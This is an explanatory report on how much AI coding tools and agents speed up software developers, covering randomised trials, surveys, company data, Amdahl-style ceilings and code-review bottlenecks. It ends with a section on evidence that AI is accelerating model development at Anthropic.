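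A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. With AI, seven take 55 minutes each and three take 12 minutes each, so the total falls from 600 minutes to 421, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial includes only the other seven, whose total falls from 420 minutes to 385, a saving of 8%.

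METR's pay cut from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Developers who used agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. This could bias the result in either direction, depending on whether they counted the wait. Some also said that the quality of the finished work, or the number of tests they wrote, differed when they used AI.

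METR thinks the estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. The bias also grows as models become more useful, because fewer developers will agree to work without them. A weak result from a trial like this is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped getting more useful.

### One model against another

One alternative METR suggested in February was to give everyone the same task, which it did in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Uplift is how much more a person gets done in the same time with AI than without it, or with one model than with another. The pilot randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives a language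 model further training.

People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

This design avoids the main problems of the second trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have no reason to refuse to take part, and nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best. How long an agent runs in the background also matters less, because the design limits active human time.

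The pilot also tests whether models have reached a plateau in usefulness, by measuring whether a further improvement still helps someone who already has a capable agent. It compares two models released four months apart, both newer than Claude Opus 4.5, whereas a comparison between AI and no AI can show a large benefit even if all of it dates from 2025. On this task, the improvement helped a lot. That counts against O'Bryant's view that better models will matter much less from now on, particularly because making a script faster is the kind of checkable work for which he thinks models are already good enough.

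The study is a pilot on a single task, and METR reviews notes like this one less thoroughly than its full research posts. The task has one clear measure of success, which the model can check by running the script. The result may not apply to designing a program that other people will have to maintain.

Measuring a speed-up in time can also make a small difference in the finished work look large. Later improvements to a slow program usually take longer to find than the first ones. Suppose that people with the older model cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in the first 4.4 hours, and to 18 by the end of the day. If people with the newer model reach 18 minutes after 4.4 hours, they have worked 1.8 times as fast, but their script takes only 10% less time to run than the other group's did at that point.

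### Time saved, tasks completed and value delivered

A single speed-up figure can't describe a whole job, because AI helps with some tasks more than others and people change what they do in response. In a May note on task substitution, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time needed for a pull request but doesn't change the time needed for a document, and the engineer still splits the day equally.

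To put a number on value, METR assumes that the engineer needs a balance of both kinds of work:

value = √(documents × pull requests)

The size of the engineer's gain depends on the measure:

| Measure | Before AI | With AI | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one pull request | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 times as fast |
| Pull requests per day | 4 | 8 | 2 times as many |
| Tasks of both kinds per day | 8 | 12 | 1.5 times as many |
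| Time for the old day's work | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.33 times as fast |
| Value per day | 4 | 5.7 | 1.41 times as much |

A researcher who timed only pull requests, or a manager who counted only pull requests, would conclude that AI had doubled the engineer's speed, even though the engineer delivers only 41% more value.

METR shows that, under simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between two measures of time saved. The lower one, 1.33 in this example, uses the mix of tasks the engineer did before AI, so it leaves out the benefit of moving to work that now takes less time. The upper one, 1.5, uses the engineer's current mix of tasks. It is too high because it counts the time needed to do all of them by hand, including those nobody would have done without AI.

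The measures differ more as the speed-up on some tasks grows. If a pull request originally took five hours and now takes one, the speed-up is 1.67 times on the old mix of tasks and 3 times on the new mix, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. In an extreme case, AI sped up Luu's analysis of unreported faults roughly 60 times, but he wouldn't have thought that work worth doing by hand. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

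This ranking depends on people knowing how much AI helps them and choosing their tasks accordingly. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that they do. Developers who overestimate AI might spend too much time on work they hand to it, so the value they deliver could rise by less than even the lower measure suggests.

The difference also affects estimates for the whole economy. A 2025 study of Claude conversations estimated the gain in economy-wide productivity at about 17%. It estimated that Claude cut the time for the tasks in those conversations by 80%, and assumed the same saving for every task of the same general type. METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high, because people bring Claude the tasks on which it helps most. Translating one paragraph may become five times as fast without the rest of a translator's work speeding up as much.

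### How much faster do developers think they are?

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast on tasks but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. O'Bryant's guess that AI has doubled productivity is at the top of that range.

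The respondents also thought that their gains were growing. On one of the questions about value, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. These answers suggest that the respondents were still benefiting from new models, but they gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. In its first trial, which was running in March 2025, METR measured a slowdown, although in a different group of people.

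METR doubts the size of the reported gains. Its staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to.

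The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which suggests that respondents at least believed their answers. But nobody actually had to give up the money, and an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer, so METR treats this as weak evidence.

However, InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Only 28% reported noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

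Claude, GPT and Gemini models all improved on coding tests over the year covered by the Atlassian result, so a real loss of more than half the benefit would need some other cause, such as more time spent correcting AI's output. Developers may also have changed what they compare themselves with, because after a year of daily use it is hard to remember how long a task took without AI. Neither survey timed anyone's work, and the two disagree about whether savings were growing.

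### What companies measured

The first experiments tested code completion, in which a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next few lines. In one laboratory experiment, programmers with Copilot finished a task 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task, writing a very basic web server, is unlike most development work and had probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

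Gains inside companies were smaller. In field trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large unnamed American company, those randomly given access to Copilot completed 26% more tasks on average. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that junior developers gained most, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. This fits the result of METR's first trial, which studied developers of the latter kind. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports a larger increase in weekly pull requests at Microsoft (13% to 22%) than at Accenture (8% to 9%).

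Coding agents arrived later. The best company study of them, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), covers Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that run in a terminal. It uses records from tens of thousands of engineers between January and April 2026, and estimates that engineers who adopted the agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The increase lasted all four months, so it wasn't just a novelty effect.

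Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, including a version that could act as an agent. The 24% is therefore the gain from adding terminal agents to those tools, and the total gain from AI could be larger.

The engineers chose whether to use the agents. The odds of trying Copilot CLI were 34% higher for engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week than for those who had created none. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore had to estimate what adopters would have done without the agents, which is less certain than comparing randomly assigned groups. They also warn that a merged pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers.

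The measured gain from AI can depend on what a company counts. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports in *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* that developers with AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations' measures of delivery stayed flat. If both increases describe the same developers, each completed task involved about 64% more pull requests than before.

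### Defects and review

Counting pull requests also misses the problems that extra code can cause. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, asks developers about throughput (how quickly and how often their team releases changes) and instability (how often releases fail or need urgent repair). Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on answers from nearly 5,000 people, linked AI use to higher throughput, whereas the previous year's report had linked it to lower throughput. AI use was still linked to more instability, which DORA attributes to teams that have adapted for speed without improving the systems that catch mistakes.

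DORA's results are correlations between survey answers, so they can't show that AI caused either change. Teams that already release quickly may also be quicker to adopt AI.

In May 2026 DORA published a separate report on the financial return from AI. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the report describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months before output rises. A study that lasts only a few weeks could therefore miss much of the benefit.

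*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about the same report, repeats claims that incidents (failures in software that people are using) per pull request rose by 242% and incidents per month by nearly 60%. Both figures could describe the same teams only if the number of pull requests fell by more than half, which would contradict the rise in throughput. They probably come from different data, so neither is safe to use as a general estimate.

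The post also cites a figure that is easier to interpret, from DORA's financial model, in which the share of releases that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. The number of failures rises faster than that share because the team also makes more releases. A team that made 100 releases a month would have had five failures. If it now makes 130, in line with the 30% increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, it will have nearly eight, an increase of 56%.

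Records from other companies suggest that reviewers are under growing pressure. The review article *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that Faros AI was tracking 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar complaints about reviews and reliability from a survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools.

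Code written with AI can save one developer time but take a colleague longer to review. If an agent saves its user an hour but the pull request takes a colleague 40 minutes longer to check, the team saves only 20 minutes. An experiment that times only the user would not count the colleague's extra 40 minutes.

More recent data show more improvement in quality than in delivery. CircleCI runs automatic tests on its customers' code. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), an article in the company's newsletter, analysed 22 million of these runs from August 2026. Developers usually write each change on a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main branch when it is ready. Since the first quarter, daily activity had grown by 40% on feature branches but only 17% on main branches. The pass rate for tests on main branches had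 recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing failures faster.

Developers were therefore starting more work than they finished. Confident Commit uses Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, to explain the effect on waiting times:

average time to finish a change = changes in progress / changes finished per week

If a team has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week, each change takes two weeks. If agents let the team work on 40 changes at once, but reviewers can still approve only 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. Customers then wait twice as long for a feature they request, even though every developer on the team may feel faster.

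Some teams avoid this. The busiest 5% of main branches ran 10.4 times as often as the typical one, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter, and their teams had increased both the work they started and the work they merged. Since all these teams could buy much the same models, the difference between them is more likely to come from the steps that agents haven't sped up. By Amdahl's law, those steps limit how much faster the whole process can get.

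## How is the ceiling on productivity gains estimated?

Amdahl's law converts the share of a job that AI speeds up into a limit on how much faster the whole job can get. If agents only write, debug and test code, studies of how developers spend their time imply a ceiling of about 1.6 times the current speed. The ceiling rises to about 2 times if agents also take over review, documentation and specification. These figures assume that agents never learn to do the rest of the job, and that people use AI to finish the same work sooner instead of taking on more.

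### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl presented his argument in 1967, and it explains why extra processors help so little when part of a program can't use them. The same arithmetic works for people. Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI. AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, so that part now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

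S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a feature needs ten hours of work and four of them are spent writing code, p is 0.4. If AI makes the coding three times as fast, the job takes 7 hours 20 minutes, and S is 1.36. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 6 hours 24 minutes, and S is 1.56. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other six hours would remain, so S can't exceed 1.67.

AI can also create work. If checking the AI's code takes two extra hours, or 0.2 of the original time, the tenfold case takes 8.4 hours and S falls to 1.19.

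The table shows the overall speed-up for other values, without extra review:

| Share of work accelerated (p) | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 95% | 2.73 | 6.9 | 20 |

A tenfold overall gain means doing ten hours of work in one, so AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work. If it sped up exactly 90%, it would have to do that part instantly. If it sped up 95%, it would have to do that part 19 times as fast as a person.

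Raising the coding speed-up from threefold to tenfold adds only 15% to overall speed when p is 0.4. Coding then takes up just 6% of the remaining time, so an even faster model can save very little more time. This is one way better models can matter less and less to a developer, but it applies only if they keep improving at the same part of the job.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If engineers spend 20% of their time generating designs and AI makes that step 20 times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.235 times as fast. The paper presents this as a warning against assuming that a 20-fold gain in one stage carries over to the whole, not as a forecast. Real projects don't run as a single sequence of stages, and agents may speed up other stages too.

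### How developers divide their time

The ceiling for actual developers depends on how much of their time goes on work that AI can speed up. In *Today was a Good Day*, Meyer, Barr and colleagues analysed 5,971 responses from Microsoft developers about how they spent their days. In *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home*, Russo et al. (2021) asked 192 software engineers about the same 15 activities in April 2020. Both studies predate coding agents, so they are suited to estimating the total gain over working without AI.

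Each row below adds activities to the ones above it and gives the ceiling if AI did all of them instantly:

| Work that AI does | Microsoft share | Ceiling | 2020 survey share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 1.2 | 18% | 1.2 |
| + fixing bugs | 31% | 1.4 | 28% | 1.4 |
| + testing | 39% | 1.6 | 39% | 1.6 |
| + documentation and code review | 45% | 1.8 | 49% | 2.0 |
| + specification | 48% | 1.9 | 55% | 2.2 |

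Russo et al. also give Microsoft's coding share as 15% in one place, but the shares add up to 100% only if it is 17%. The ceiling rounds to 1.2 either way.

Most of the remaining time at Microsoft went to meetings (15%), email (10%), breaks, helping colleagues and interruptions. A tenfold gain would therefore require AI to remove most of this time as well.

People who work alone have a higher ceiling. Without the time the Microsoft developers spent on meetings, email, helping others, networking, administration and interruptions, coding, debugging and testing make up 63% of the remaining work, which gives a ceiling of 2.7. Adding review, documentation and specification raises it to 4.4. A solo developer and an employee of a large company could therefore accurately report very different gains from the same model.

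Estimates of coding time depend as much on how a survey categorizes work as on whom it asks. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and put coding at only about 11% of the week and debugging at 9%. But it divided the week into 16 activities, counting refactoring and writing tests separately from coding, and some developers already used AI tools. Only 8% of those invited completed the survey, which also coincided with a security drive that may have changed their usual week.

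By contrast, a field study cited in *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021) found that developers spend 58% of their time understanding programs. This time is spread across the activities in the table, because developers need to understand programs while coding, debugging and reviewing. If AI eliminated all of it, the ceiling would be a 2.4x speedup. But if developers still have to understand code before they can trust it, much of the time in the "coding" row will remain.

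### Review as a bottleneck

Extra code piles up most visibly in code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared companies before and after they adopted AI tools, using differences in when they adopted them. In the August version of the paper, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by resolved tasks in project-tracking software, didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

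A November version uses a different sample of 655 firms and data up to August 2026. It estimates a 36% increase in pull requests and a borderline significant 14% increase in resolved tasks, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The earlier version had ruled out an increase in resolved tasks that large. Either the estimate is sensitive to which firms and months it covers, or resolved tasks had started to catch up with pull requests.

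Developers also waited 56% longer for approval of their changes. Reviewers took longer to start, spent longer once they had started, and wrote 39% more comments per change. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 23% less labour into coding and 43% more into review. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were still checking the changes they approved.

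Given these figures, the two extra hours in the earlier example look pessimistic. If review takes 5% of developers' time, as Meyer and colleagues found, a 43% increase in review time adds only 0.02 to the total, and the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.51. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a higher estimate of 6.4 hours a week, or 16% of a 40-hour week, which would lower the speed-up to 1.41. Most of the harm comes from waiting for review, which delays a release without using anyone's working hours.

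*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies one company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI-written changes took 22% longer from start to merge. They received more comments but no more rounds of revision, so the extra effort seems to have come from reviewers rather than from authors revising their code.

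Weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from Faros AI in which teams that used AI heavily had 91% longer review times and 154% larger pull requests. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so had an interest in that answer.

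Review effort varies between agents too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five agents and reports that Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of the other groups and waited longer for a first review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of public projects using the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about whether AI-written changes are larger, are accepted more often or take more effort to review.

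AI reviewers don't necessarily remove the code review bottleneck. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each one. Contributors sent in more changes, which used up some of the time the tool might have saved. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported no link at a large multinational company between using AI review and finding it easier to keep up with reviews.

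### Why the ceiling moves

The ceiling depends on p, the share of the work that agents speed up, and p rises whenever agents learn to do another part of the job. If agents that work ten times as fast go from doing 40% of the work to 70%, the overall speed-up rises from 1.56 times to 2.7 times. Making them faster at only the original 40% could not raise it above 1.67 times.

AI won't speed up every activity equally, so a more realistic version of the formula gives each one its own share and speed-up:

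S = 1 / (p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + … + pₙ/sₙ)

Suppose coding, debugging and testing (39% of time in Microsoft's pre-AI breakdown) become ten times as fast, and review, documentation and specification (9%) become twice as fast. The remaining 52% doesn't change, so the work takes 0.039 + 0.045 + 0.52 = 0.604 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.66. If the company could also halve the time people spend on meetings and email, the speed-up would reach 2.09.

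Turning more commits into more releases doesn't require a better model. Mert Demirer's study found that commits rose 180% but releases rose only 30%. He told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, that the gap reflects ways of working designed before AI. He recommends smaller teams, which have less to coordinate, and moving people to the later stages of development.

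His figures allow a rough check on the time-use estimates. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, Amdahl's law implies that AI accelerated about 36% of the work. That falls between the table's 28–31% for coding and debugging and its 39% when testing is included. The agreement may be partly luck, since commits and releases don't measure time.

### More work in the same time

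Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with a faster computer usually tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones early. Gustafson's law fixes the time and asks how much more work fits into it:

S = (1 − q) + q × s

Here q is the share of time people spend on the accelerated work after they get the faster tool. A developer who codes for 16 hours of a 40-hour week, and keeps doing so after coding becomes ten times as fast, does in those 16 hours what once took 160. Adding the other 24 hours gives 184 hours of work by the old standard, or 4.6 times the original 40. Under Amdahl's law, the same developer finishes the old week's work in 25.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.56.

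Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law answer different questions, and which is closer to the truth depends on the value of the extra work. For METR's engineer, who split the day equally between documents and pull requests, Amdahl's law gave the lower figure of 1.33, Gustafson's law gave the upper figure of 1.5, and the gain in value was 1.41.

Developers do take on more work with AI. Osmani says in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) that in an ordinary week he ships things he wouldn't have attempted in the same time a year earlier. Cheaper code makes such projects worthwhile, but the gain from each is limited. Suppose an internal tool would save a company £3,000 but cost £5,000 to build, so the company doesn't build it. If AI halves the cost to £2,500, the company builds the tool and gains £500. Counting the tool as £5,000 of extra output, because that is what it used to cost, would overstate the benefit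 tenfold.

In general, a project that becomes worthwhile only because of AI is worth less than its old cost, because otherwise someone would have built it already. This fits what Demirer and colleagues saw in the app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total usage didn't. However, the old cost doesn't indicate the value of a project that nobody could have built before at any realistic price.

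### Parallel agents and human attention

Running several agents at once lets a developer use the time otherwise spent waiting. Suppose an agent works on a task alone for 50 minutes, and the developer spends 10 minutes on the instructions and the final check. With one agent, the developer completes one task an hour and is free for most of it. With n agents, the rate is:

tasks per hour = the smaller of n / (w + a) and 1 / a

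Here w is the agent's working time and a is the developer's attention per task, both in hours. Six agents complete six tasks an hour and take up all of the developer's attention, so adding a seventh creates a queue without increasing output.

From that point, faster agents don't help. If they needed 25 minutes per task instead of 50, the developer would need fewer of them but could still check only six tasks an hour. Halving the attention each task needs, from 10 minutes to 5, would double the rate to 12. If the developer instead needed an extra two minutes per task to remember what each agent was doing, the rate would drop from six to five.

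Practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from experience. They recommended running several agents at once, with automated tests and security scans. The tests and scans matter because they reduce the attention a developer must give each task. So for a developer with many agents, attention per finished task is a better measure of a new model's usefulness than coding speed.

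### Can more code make up for less judgement?

Amdahl's law also doesn't account for cases where quickly produced code can replace slower parts of the job. For example, a team might build three prototypes and let customers choose instead of holding a long design meeting, or write thousands of extra tests so that reviewers have less to read.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If code becomes 1% cheaper relative to human judgement, people use σ% more code for each unit of judgement. A standard production function, which is a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields, gives the overall gain if people divide their time in the best way:

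S = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Here p is the share of time spent on coding before AI. When σ is 0, every feature needs a fixed amount of each input and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it becomes S = s^p, the Cobb-Douglas form, which also appears in estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. With p at 0.4, the results are:

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding 10 times as fast | Instant coding |
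|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.60 | no ceiling |

Productivity gains have a ceiling only when σ is below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for AI's output and the human work that follows, according to an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. That is close to Amdahl's assumption, and it explains how agents that work alongside developers could raise lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

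The estimate describes how companies worked between 2022 and 2026, when a person usually had to approve each change. If companies change their policies to rely on automated tests instead of some reviews, σ will rise, which will raise the ceiling.

### A lasting limit or a temporary one?

O'Bryant's guess of a twofold gain matches the ceilings from the time-use studies, but he bases it on models' lack of judgement about things like maintainable structure. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) builds a formal model from a similar idea. It treats a project as many small decisions, a share of which are novel, meaning that the agent can't predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the results and correct mistakes. In this model, as long as the novel share stays above zero, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort, however capable the agent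 is.

In one of Liang's simulations, 30% of decisions are novel. Replacing a weak agent with a much more capable one that corrects most of its own errors cuts human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36. People spend 0.30 of the remaining 0.36 units telling the agent what to do in novel cases, so even a perfect agent could save little more effort.

However, Liang's model doesn't imply a twofold limit or any other specific limit. In another simulation, human effort per decision is 1.05 units when the agent can infer none of what the person wants, and 0.06 when it can infer 99%. Effort still grows in proportion to the project's size, but it is about 17 times lower. The limit would therefore stay near twofold only if AI models stopped getting better at working out what people want. Willison reports that Fable 5.2's taste almost matches his own, which is evidence that they are still improving,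 although it is only one person's impression. Liang also says the model would fail if agents could learn during a task, because they would then need less and less instruction as a project went on.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) disagrees, arguing that agents can already find defects, enforce style and share knowledge about the code more cheaply than human reviewers. It describes mandatory human review of AI-written code as unstable and says it makes review the next bottleneck. *Level Up!* cites OpenAI and StrongDM as companies that have already built software factories with little or no human involvement.

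Some evidence suggests that less human review need not mean worse software. At the company that told engineers to double their output, reverts and follow-up fixes showed no sudden drop in quality, even though people reviewed far fewer changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* also found that the maintenance problems people feared from AI-written code had not appeared on its measures. But humans may have given the agents well-defined tasks, and the problems caused by poor structure can take years to appear. This evidence is far from enough to show that human review is already redundant. Woodruff writes that 79% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's November sample had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing.

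Chen and Stratton simulated how the disagreement could affect software output. If review keeps its current pace, output rises 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341%, to about 4.4 times its starting level, which is still short of a tenfold increase.

Researchers could test the two positions by measuring the human time needed for each accepted change, including specification, review and later repairs. If human judgement sets a lasting limit, this time will level off while models keep improving, and finished work per developer will stop rising at around twice its level before AI. If the limit is temporary, each generation of models will reduce the time further. Researchers would have to compare changes of similar size and importance, because developers hand over harder work as models improve. They would also have to follow the code for a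 year or more, because a company can cut review time immediately by approving changes that nobody has read. A company could run the best-controlled version of this test by skipping human review on a random sample of changes, then checking whether they fail more often or are harder to modify later than reviewed changes.

So far, the limit seems to be rising for simple changes but not for difficult ones. The company with the doubling target eventually let AI review and approve some changes automatically, which shortened the wait for many pull requests. The queue for changes that needed substantive review never returned to its earlier speed.

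## Is AI speeding up the improvement of AI models?

AI companies develop software, including the next generation of coding models. If AI speeds up their work, models could improve faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration. The evidence that the pace increased is fairly good, but the evidence about the cause is much harder to judge because Anthropic redacted most of it.

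The cause matters because the easy gains from reinforcement learning may be running out. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much research as the last. If researchers work at a constant speed, each one will take twice as long as the last. But if each improvement lets them work twice as fast, improvements will keep arriving at the same pace, and if it lets them work three times as fast, the pace will increase.

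### What METR found at Anthropic

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

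The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judges overall that the pace roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

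Part of the increase may have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, and says including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

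All these figures are for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to more complex work. For example, models' progress at fixing bugs could become twice as fast without their progress at structuring programs speeding up as much.

### What Anthropic redacted

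Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

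The missing evidence might not settle the question. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Anthropic described the speed-up from AI more cautiously in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

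A factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a stock-market filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She judges from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it. METR raised a similar possibility about earlier models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judging that those Anthropic had by 15 July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

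### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derive the same figure from METR's estimates.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details and METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause.

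One of those other factors could be reinforcement learning. The writer nostalgebraist makes this case in a response to METR's findings, posted in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

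This would explain why the leading score on the public index has risen steadily since September 2024, even though Anthropic sped up over that period. OpenAI led at first, and Anthropic was catching up. It would also make Anthropic's acceleration a poor guide to the future, because a company can adopt a new training method only once. But the explanation doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI. The first gains from reinforcement learning might have faded by now if AI hadn't helped researchers find new ones.

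The second alternative is that Anthropic ran more experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Taking this into account, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a company can run more experiments without increasing the compute for its main training runs any faster.

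Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of its compute use. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because if much of the acceleration came from experiments, Anthropic would need to keep adding chips at an unusual rate to repeat it.

### How much more research labour would this take?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive, because their work is only one of the inputs to progress. Cotra estimates how much more productive they would have to be. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

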